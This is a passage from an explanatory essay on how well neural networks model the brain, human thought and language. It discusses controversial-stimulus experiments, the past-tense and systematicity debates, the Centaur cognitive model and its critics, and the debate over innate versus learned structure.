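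Networks trained on everyday photographs become more brain-like than networks trained on satellite or microscope images, which fits this view fairly well. A supporter of convergence could answer that satellite images are too narrow a sample of reality, and that all three kinds of network would become alike if they were trained on everything. No one can do that, so the strong form of the convergence claim is hard to test. The weaker claim, that systems with similar inputs and tasks develop some of the same main dimensions, has good support and is enough to explain most of the scores.

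### When a prediction explains

The dispute has practical consequences, because several teams are now spending tens of millions of dollars to train large networks directly on brain data. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), Meta, Stanford and Neuralink are among the teams that released or began building such models this year. The same month, Mineault and the neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton debated in a journal whether these models will help explain the brain, and whether an explanation also requires a model of the body.

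The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick objects in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026) that "you can't explain one black box with another black box." The philosopher Chirimuuta argues in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* that the more accurately a model predicts, the less understanding it tends to give scientists. For example, a digital twin predicts the responses of a cell in the primary visual cortex better than an edge detector does, but students learn about the edge detector because they can see why it responds as it does.

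Another philosopher, Emily Sullivan, argued in a 2022 article that the obstacle to understanding is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it models, not the model's opacity. Her argument fits the work on object recognition, because we can learn that training on object recognition is enough to produce responses like those in IT without knowing what each unit in the network does. That finding partly explains why IT responds as it does, provided that the match is real and has no simpler cause.

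By this account, the controls matter more than understanding how the network works. If texture alone produces the match, the explanation fails, even if researchers understand every weight in the network. Still, Pavlick is right about a different question, which is how the brain computes its representations. A network that researchers can't interpret can't answer that, though it may explain why the brain has those representations.

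In 2011, the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed a widely used standard for that second kind of explanation. The variables in a model should correspond to parts and activities of the real mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables should correspond to causal relations in that mechanism. Few deep networks meet this standard unit by unit, but perhaps they shouldn't have to. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argue that it's enough for a network's stages to map onto a brain's stages about as well as one animal's map onto another's, since even two monkeys' brains don't match neuron by neuron.

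Standard scores show whether the variables in one layer carry the same information as the neurons in one area, but they don't test cause and effect. This can matter in practice, as in the mouse cortex, where the network that best fitted normal activity was not the best at predicting the effects of shutting down an area.

### Experiments that can tell rivals apart

Researchers can learn more from prediction by choosing stimuli on which rival models disagree. The Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026) gives the example of handwritten digits. People and models all recognise ordinary digits almost perfectly, so the results can't distinguish the models. Researchers therefore use an algorithm to design an image that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7, and ask people what it is.

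In a 2020 experiment on such "controversial" digits, Tal Golan, Prashant Raju and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte found that the best match to people was a model that learns what images of each digit look like and picks the digit that would best account for a given image. Most classifiers learn only the features that distinguish one digit from another.

Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, applied the method to faces. Their six networks differed only in their training. Two learned to identify people and two to reconstruct the picture, with one of each pair trained on photographs and the other on computer-generated faces. The fifth learned to label ordinary objects. The sixth learned "inverse rendering", or working out the three-dimensional shape, colouring, pose and lighting that produced the picture.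 In all, 864 people ranked pairs of faces by how different they looked.

| Faces in the test | Randomly chosen pairs | Pairs chosen to make the networks disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated, seen from the front | No reliable difference between any two networks | Identification and reconstruction networks trained on generated faces fell behind the other four |
| Computer-generated, seen from varying angles | Three networks led, including inverse rendering | Inverse rendering and reconstruction trained on photographs beat the rest |
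| Photorealistic | Identification trained on photographs beat the other five | Same pattern |

A researcher who tested only one of these networks on the front-facing random pairs could have reported a good match and attributed it to the task the network had learned. The controversial pairs revealed differences that the random pairs had not. They also widened the gap between the best networks and the noise ceiling, so the networks had scored well on the random pairs partly because those pairs were an easier test.

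The network that did best depended on the test faces, so the study doesn't settle what human face perception is for. Networks trained on photographs generally did better than their counterparts trained on generated faces, sometimes even when the test faces were generated. This suggests that experience with real faces matters, whatever the training goal.

Similar ambiguity occurs in hearing. Skrill (2025), in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal Adversarial Robustness*, compared ordinary networks with networks trained to resist misleading sounds. The two kinds behave quite differently, but their predictions of brain scans for natural sounds were almost identical. Controversial stimuli, which are sounds or pictures chosen to separate the models, are hard to use in brain experiments, partly because a set that works for one person has to work for others as well.

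Researchers can also use a network to control neurons. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) describes using a network to alter photographs slightly so that they raised or lowered activity at chosen sites in monkey IT. Activity at the other sites in the group typically changed very little. A network that had only learned a feature that accompanies the one the neuron responds to in ordinary photographs should do badly at this, because altering that feature would not change the neuron's activity.

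A more demanding version of the test requires images that produce exact firing rates. In Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), Jacob Prince, Binxu Wang and colleagues had several leading networks design series of images that should drive a neuron at 11 different firing rates, some far beyond those it normally reaches. They then showed the images to monkeys. The networks had seemed equally good at predicting the neurons' responses, but they performed differently on this test.

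Both methods change only the visual input. They can show that a network matches the brain's responses to a wider range of pictures, but two different mechanisms could still produce the same responses. To test the mechanism, researchers have to change something inside both systems. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, recommends perturbing AI models much as biologists perturb flies or mice. Networks are well suited to this because researchers can silence any unit and then restore it exactly.

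Researchers can also silence parts of the brain for such an experiment. In 2019 Rishi Rajalingham and James DiCarlo injected a drug that temporarily silenced patches of monkey IT a few millimetres across. Silencing each patch impaired a different set of object discriminations. A network that works like IT should show the same impairments when researchers remove the matching units.

It's usually unclear which network units correspond to a patch of cortex silenced by a drug. Researchers typically predict each neuron's activity from a weighted sum over a whole layer, so no single set of units corresponds to the patch, and a researcher could try many sets until one gave the right errors. To avoid this, the researcher has to choose the units before seeing the drug's effects. Models with one unit for each identified cell, such as the network based on the fly's wiring, have this correspondence from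 the start, so they can give a definite prediction of what a fly will stop doing when one type of cell is silenced.

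## Do neural networks model human thought and language?

The psychologists who revived neural networks in the 1980s mainly wanted to explain thought and language. Their critics argued that networks lacked the ability to combine ideas freely, which every human mind has. Both sides began with small models of single skills, and the best known of these learned English verbs.

### One network for "walked" and "sang"

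Children learning English often say "went" correctly at first, then sometimes say "goed", and later return to "went". The usual explanation was that they had discovered a rule, "add -ed", and applied it too widely until they learned the exceptions. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland published a network that went through similar stages without storing any rule.

Their model closely resembled the perceptron. It had 460 input units for the sounds of a verb, 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense, and a weight from every input to every output, 211,600 in all. They trained it with an error-correction rule like Rosenblatt's, first on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then on those ten plus 410 others, most of them regular. After the new verbs were added, the network started adding "-ed" to irregular verbs it had got right before, and then slowly went back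 to producing the correct forms.

A toy example shows how one set of weights can handle both regular and irregular verbs. Suppose an output unit adds "-ed" if its total input is above 0. It has a weight of 1 from a unit that is on for every verb and −2 from a unit that is on for verbs that rhyme with "sing". The total for "walk" is 1, so the unit adds "-ed". The total for both "sing" and the made-up verb "spling" is 1 − 2 = −1, so the unit doesn't add "-ed" to either. People asked for the past tense of "spling" often say "splang" or "splung".

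Steven Pinker and Alan Prince criticized the model in 1988. They pointed out that the dip in performance came from the sudden switch from ten verbs to 420, and that children's vocabularies don't jump like that. The network also got about a third of the new regular verbs wrong; for example, it gave "membled" as the past tense of "mail". And because it received only sounds, it had to treat "ring" and "wring" alike, although their past tenses are "rang" and "wrung". Any model given only a verb's sound would have this last problem.

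Better networks avoided most of these errors. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a modern recurrent network that correctly formed the past tense of nearly all the regular verbs it had not seen. A year later Maria Corkery and colleagues found that such a network's answers for made-up verbs varied with its random starting weights and matched people's answers less well than Kirov and Cotterell had reported. The network had learned to form past tenses, but it was much less clear that it had learned in the way people do.

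### John loves Mary

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a more general objection in 1988, which applied to every network of this kind:

1. Thoughts come in families. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity.
2. A theory of the mind has to explain why this is always so, and it isn't enough for the theory to permit it.
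3. If a thought is built from symbols by rules, the explanation is easy. The thought that John loves Mary contains symbols for John, loving and Mary, so a mind that can build it already has everything it needs to build the reverse.
4. A network can represent the two thoughts by any two patterns of activity. A designer could just as easily build a network that represents one and not the other.
5. Networks therefore don't explain systematicity, unless they are wired to carry out a symbol system. In that case the symbol system is the theory of the mind, and the network only describes its implementation.

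The third step has a weakness, because a symbol system whose only rule produces "John loves Mary" can't produce "Mary loves John." The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued that symbolic theories therefore also have to assume that the mind has the right sort of rules.

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist who worked with Rumelhart and McClelland, replied by showing how a network could represent who does what without using symbols. His method multiplies the pattern for a person by the pattern for a role. Let John be the numbers (2, 1), Mary (1, 3), the role of lover (1, 1) and the role of loved (1, −1). Multiplying each of John's numbers by each of the lover's numbers gives 2, 2, 1, 1. Mary as the loved one gives 1, −1, 3, −3. Adding the two lists gives the activity of four units:

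- John loves Mary: 3, 1, 4, −2
- Mary loves John: 3, −1, 4, 2

No unit stands for John, but another part of the network can recover who the lover is by averaging the first two numbers and then the last two. "John loves Mary" gives 2 and 1, which represent John, and "Mary loves John" gives 1 and 3, which represent Mary. The averaging uses the same weights whoever the lover is, so a network that can represent and decode one of these thoughts can do the same with the other.

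Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that John is not literally part of the pattern 3, 1, 4, −2 in the way a word is part of a sentence, and so can't affect what happens next. This seems wrong, since a network can recover John with a weighted sum and act on the result. Their better point was that Smolensky had chosen this scheme and nothing forces a network to adopt it.

Networks can learn a method that does a similar job to Smolensky's scheme, though it isn't exactly the same. In 2023 Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt studied how language models keep track of facts in a prompt, such as which person lives in which city. The models add a similar marker to the person and to the matching city. When the researchers swapped the markers, the models' answers changed accordingly.

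### Recombining known words

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested systematicity in 2018 by training recurrent networks to turn commands into actions, so that "walk twice" became WALK WALK. When trained on a random 80% of about 21,000 commands, the best network got over 99% of the rest right. In another test, the training commands included "jump" only by itself, but "walk", "run" and "look" in all their combinations. The networks then got only about 1% of commands like "jump twice" right. A person who knows "walk twice" and has just learned "jump" can follow "jump twice" without trouble.

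In 2023, Lake and Baroni published a network that could combine newly learned words in ways it had not seen. They trained a transformer on a long series of small puzzles, each with its own made-up words and rules, so it had to work out the rules from a few examples to do well. They gave people similar puzzles. If "dax" means a red circle, "dax fep" means three red circles and "zup" means a yellow circle, then "zup fep" should mean three yellow circles. People gave the expected answer about 81% of the time. The network did about as well and made some of the same mistakes, such as translating each word into one circle. It failed completely when commands required longer outputs than any in its training.

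The 2023 result counters the claim that networks can't be systematic. It also partly supports Fodor and Pylyshyn's point, because the standard network design didn't guarantee systematicity, which had to come from training. But people may also need training to become systematic, since children practise combining words for years.

Language models have since gone far beyond these puzzles. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. The proof has 17 million lines, which a computer can check. Neuroskeptic (2026) reports rewriting *AI and Human Self-Understanding*, a nearly finished essay on what AI reveals about the mind, because of the proof. A system that could use known ideas only in combinations it had already seen could not produce such a proof. Arguments that networks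 are too weak to model thought have therefore lost most of their force.

The debate is now about whether networks reason as people do, and some failures suggest differences. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Models easily reverse a fact that is given in the prompt, so the asymmetry comes from how they store facts and has little to do with which thoughts they can represent. People also find some facts harder to recall in reverse.

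Other evidence suggests a similarity between language models and people. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* compares language models with the best symbolic model of how people learn rules such as "blue or round" from examples. The language models fitted people's answers at least as well. They also made different predictions from the symbolic model, which suggests that they weren't just implementing the same rules. If so, the dilemma in Fodor and Pylyshyn's last step doesn't apply to them.

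### Centaur

Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, is an ambitious attempt to model human thought with a network. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected data from 160 experiments for *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. About 60,000 people made 10.7 million choices in these experiments. The researchers rewrote each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, and which key they pressed. The collection, called Psych-101, includes gambling games, memory tests and category learning.

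The team started with Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion weights. They added new weights equal to 0.15% of that number and trained only the new ones, using only the model's errors in predicting the words that recorded a person's choice. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

The score is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's actual choice, averaged over choices. Lower scores are better, and random guessing between two options scores 0.69. A score of 0.44 means the model typically assigned the person's choice a probability of about 64%.

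| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Model built for that kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar game with a new story, magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A choice among three slot machines, when training had included two or more than three | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject left out of training | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

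The first row is a strong result because Centaur beat specialised models in all but one experiment. The two middle rows are weaker tests of new situations because the games closely resemble ones in the training data. The specialised model for three slot machines barely beat random guessing, which scores 1.10, so Llama is the harder comparison there. The last row is the best evidence that Centaur learned something general about people, although the improvement is modest.

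Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play through three experiments using its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In one gambling game it earned an average of 54.1 points, against 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. But Musslick, Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that the behaviour Centaur generates diverges from people's, even where it predicts their next choice well. Predicting is easier because the model is given the person's real earlier choices. When it generates its own, each unlikely choice affects the ones that follow.

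### What Centaur's predictions depend on

Bowers and colleagues, who had already criticised deep networks as models of vision, responded with *Centaur: A model without a theory*. They praised Psych-101 as a resource but objected that Centaur lacks even the most basic limits of human thought. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* reports that, in Bowers and colleagues' tests, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and could be prompted to respond in one millisecond. Psych-101 includes tests of digit memory, so Centaur was trained on examples of people forgetting. Presumably it learned to imitate people at the lengths they were tested on, and outside that range relied on Llama's ability to copy text from its prompt.

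Some language models can also miss small changes of wording that alter people's moral judgments. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of 30 descriptions of moral and immoral acts by altering a word or even a letter. People gave cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" an average rating of −2.94, on a scale where negative numbers mean immoral. When "shame" was changed to "shave", the rating rose to 0.48. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, gave −3.9 and −3.82. The study also found notable discrepancies between Centaur's ratings and people's. A more capable model would probably notice the change in meaning, so this test is mainly evidence about the models it used.

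The most serious charge is that Centaur gets its scores from a shortcut. A person's successive choices are related, so a model can use earlier choices to predict later ones without information about the task. Suppose someone repeats their previous choice 80% of the time. A model that uses only this pattern scores 0.50 on that person, better than the specialised models' average of 0.56 in the table (lower is better). *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) reports that Centaur beat specialised models even when the text included no task at all, and did worse than them on other tasks without the record of earlier choices.

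Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tried three changes on the four tasks that Centaur predicts best:

- **No instructions.** They deleted the instructions but kept the account of each trial.
- **Choices only.** They deleted everything except the keys the person pressed.
- **Misleading instructions.** They replaced the instructions with an order always to output the letter J.

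Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks, both without instructions and with the misleading ones, and on two of the four when given only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that it doesn't really understand instructions. But it scored worse under all three changes than with the original text, so it used some of the information they removed.

The misleading instruction is a weaker test than it seems. Centaur is meant to predict what a person will do next, and the rest of the text showed that person pressing other keys as well as J, so a good predictor would ignore the instruction, as a human observer would. Still, other researchers who tried Centaur on *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of cognitive abilities in language models, judged the model unsuitable because it often failed to follow the instructions for some items.

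A broader test came from Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, who trained smaller models on Psych-101 in the same way and removed information from the text step by step. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

retention = (guessing score − score after removal)/(guessing score − original score)

If guessing scores 0.69, the original text gives 0.44 and the shortened text gives 0.48, retention is 0.21/0.25, or 0.84. Across 27 experiments and eight models, the averages were:

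| What the model could see | Retention |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| The layout of each trial, with what the person saw and the feedback replaced by phrases such as "a shape" | −0.12 |
| Only the record of choices, with a minimal instruction | −0.26 |

So the models rely heavily on what the person saw and the feedback they got, and Xie and Zhu's result from a few tasks doesn't hold in general. Oh and Gobet did not test Centaur itself, though their models closely resemble it, and their figures may exaggerate the loss. A negative retention means a model did worse than guessing, so it was confidently wrong, perhaps because it had never been trained on text with blanked-out details. A fairer test would train a second model on the choices alone and measure how well it does.

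They also found that a model with 600 million weights can match the 70-billion-weight one when tested on new people in familiar experiments, if enough trainable weights are added to it. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, the larger models were clearly better. Familiar experiments therefore can't be used to tell good models apart, and Centaur's wins there are little evidence of whether it works like a mind.

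Centaur's creators do not seem to have published a point-by-point reply, and they had not answered Live Science's questions when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Their nearest answer is a larger study, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), which introduced Psych-201, a new collection of data from about 208,000 people. On tasks outside its training, Centaur predicted people's behavior better than the model it came from, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This is good evidence that Centaur's advantage extends to new experiments, but it doesn't settle the shortcut dispute, because people repeat their choices in new experiments too.

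Companies first train a language model to predict text and then train it further to follow instructions or reason correctly. The study's main finding is that, across three families of models, this further training made predictions of human behaviour slightly worse, and the loss was largest in language experiments and reasoning. The loss has grown from 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Binz and colleagues suggest that models pick up human biases from text and then lose them when they learn to give correct answers. A system that proves theorems may therefore be a worse model of a typical reasoner than a less capable one, much as the most accurate image classifiers are no longer the best models of vision.

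Orr and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur leads away from a theory of the mind and towards a model of behaviour without cognition. They note that its creators called it a unified model of cognition in their first draft and made a milder claim in print. The published paper does include one case in which Centaur helped produce a theory. People chose between two products using experts' ratings, and a simple formula fitted their choices much worse than Centaur did. The team looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the formula did not, then revised the formula to mix two rules of thumb. The new formula fitted as well as Centaur, and anyone can read it. The team used the network to measure how much a theory had left to explain, as Oh and Gobet recommend.

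### How much language a learner needs

Even a model that matched adults perfectly could have learned in a very different way. Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, or about 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. Llama 3.1, the basis of Centaur, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or very roughly 11 trillion words. That is at least 130,000 times as many words as a child hears by 12. Qwen3, released in 2025, used 36 trillion tokens.

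Networks don't need trillions of words to learn grammar. Since 2023, researchers in the BabyLM challenge have trained models on at most 100 million words, many of them from transcribed speech, subtitles and children's books. One test checks which sentence a model rates as more probable in pairs such as "the cats annoy Tim" and "the cats annoys Tim". The best model of 2023 chose correctly about 85% of the time, roughly the same as Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens. People agree with the test's answers about 89% of the time. The extra text seems to mostly improve knowledge and reasoning, since no BabyLM model comes close to a modern chatbot in conversation.

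Children also learn from what they see. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera worn by one child between 6 and 25 months old, paired with what adults said at the time. When matching a word to one of four pictures, the network was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The recordings covered only about 1% of the child's waking hours. The network fell far short of a toddler's ability, but it learned to link words to things without built-in knowledge of language.

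### The lesson for learning

The networks in this section range in design from a verb model with a single layer of weights to transformers with billions of weights. Rothschild argues that the useful lesson about the mind is what they share, which is learning by small corrections. He connects this to associationism, the old view in psychology that the mind learns by gradually strengthening and weakening links between experiences.

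A standard associationist theory, published by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner in 1972, already had this form. Suppose a rat learns that a light predicts food. After each pairing, its expectation changes by

change = rate × (what happened − what all the signals together predicted)

With a learning rate of 0.2 and food counted as 1, a rat's expectation of food after a light rises from 0 to 0.2, 0.36, 0.49 and eventually close to 1. If a tone now sounds along with the light, the food is already expected, so the error is close to zero and the rat learns almost nothing about the tone. Leon Kamin found this effect in rats in the 1960s. Rescorla later noted that his formula for this learning is virtually identical to a rule for training simple networks.

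Rothschild's main evidence is how many problems engineers have turned into this kind of learning. A language model predicts the next word, and the text contains the answer. An image generator learns to predict the noise added to a picture. A chess program finds out whether it won or lost only after many moves, so it learns to predict how promising each position is, using its own later estimates as the target. If it rates a position at 0.5 and the next one at 0.7, the error is 0.2. Dopamine neurons appear to carry a similar error signal.

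This undermines one argument for inborn knowledge, that gradual learning from examples is too weak to produce anything like human thought. It also suggests an answer to the objection that people, unlike networks, can learn a word from a single example. Slow training can produce a system that learns quickly, as Lake and Baroni's 2023 network did with its puzzles. Similarly, for several weeks in a 2002 study, Linda Smith and colleagues taught toddlers names for objects grouped by shape, and the toddlers then learned new object names faster outside the laboratory.

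Language models also resemble people in some details of associative learning. People who learn to link two items sometimes come to represent them as more alike, and sometimes as less alike. *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) tests for these changes in six language models. Pairs that were moderately similar beforehand became less alike after learning, which fits one of the competing theories about people.

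AI's reliance on one learning rule is weaker evidence that the brain has only one. Engineers use backpropagation everywhere partly because their chips and software are built for it, and that reason doesn't apply to the brain. Rothschild limits his own conclusion in two other ways. A trained model working through a problem step by step doesn't look associative, even if associative learning produced it. The networks also succeed only with designs that no associationist proposed, such as attention or the shared detectors of a convolutional network.

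### What might be built in

Many developmental psychologists, including Elizabeth Spelke and Susan Carey, think infants start with specific expectations about objects, numbers and other people. Rothschild accepts that the success of general learning in AI doesn't refute this view. Associationism is a claim about how learning works, and a general learning rule could operate on inputs that evolution has already organised. He discusses a proposal by Cecilia Heyes and colleagues that the inborn differences are mostly in attention, perception and motivation, and that the central learning mechanism is general.

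The size of the genome limits what could be inborn. The human genome's roughly 3 billion letters could be stored in about 750 megabytes, while Llama's 70 billion weights take up about 140 gigabytes. The genome is too small to list the strengths of trillions of synapses individually, so it must encode compact rules for wiring the brain. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who made this argument in 2019, thinks such rules are the main reason animals can do so much soon after birth.

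The case for built-in structure has been strongest for language. Noam Chomsky has argued that language models learn impossible languages as easily as possible ones, so we can learn nothing from them about the human capacity for language. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small models on altered versions of English, some with shuffled words and some with rules that depended on counting words, which no human language seems to have. The models learned these less well than English, though the difference was small for the counting rules. In 2025 Imry Ziv and colleagues repeated the test with more languages and alterations, and found that in most cases the models learned the impossible version just as easily. If that holds up, standard transformers lack the preference for possible languages that people seem to have.

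In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues showed that a network trained to predict missing parts of videos made larger errors when objects vanished or changed shape impossibly, much as infants look longer at such events. A version trained on only one week of video still did better than chance. A newborn is awake for about a week in total during its first three weeks, so an expectation that appears at a few months of age could be learned. The successful network predicted a more abstract description of the video that it had learned itself, whereas networks that predicted the raw pixels did little better than chance.

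Researchers can control everything a newly hatched chick sees, which they can't do with an infant. Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood raised chicks in chambers that contained a single object, then trained vision transformers on simulated views from the same chambers. The chicks and the models both learned to recognise the object from new angles, so for this ability a general learner with a chick's experience was enough. Researchers could use the same method to test expectations about number, where the case for inborn knowledge is stronger.
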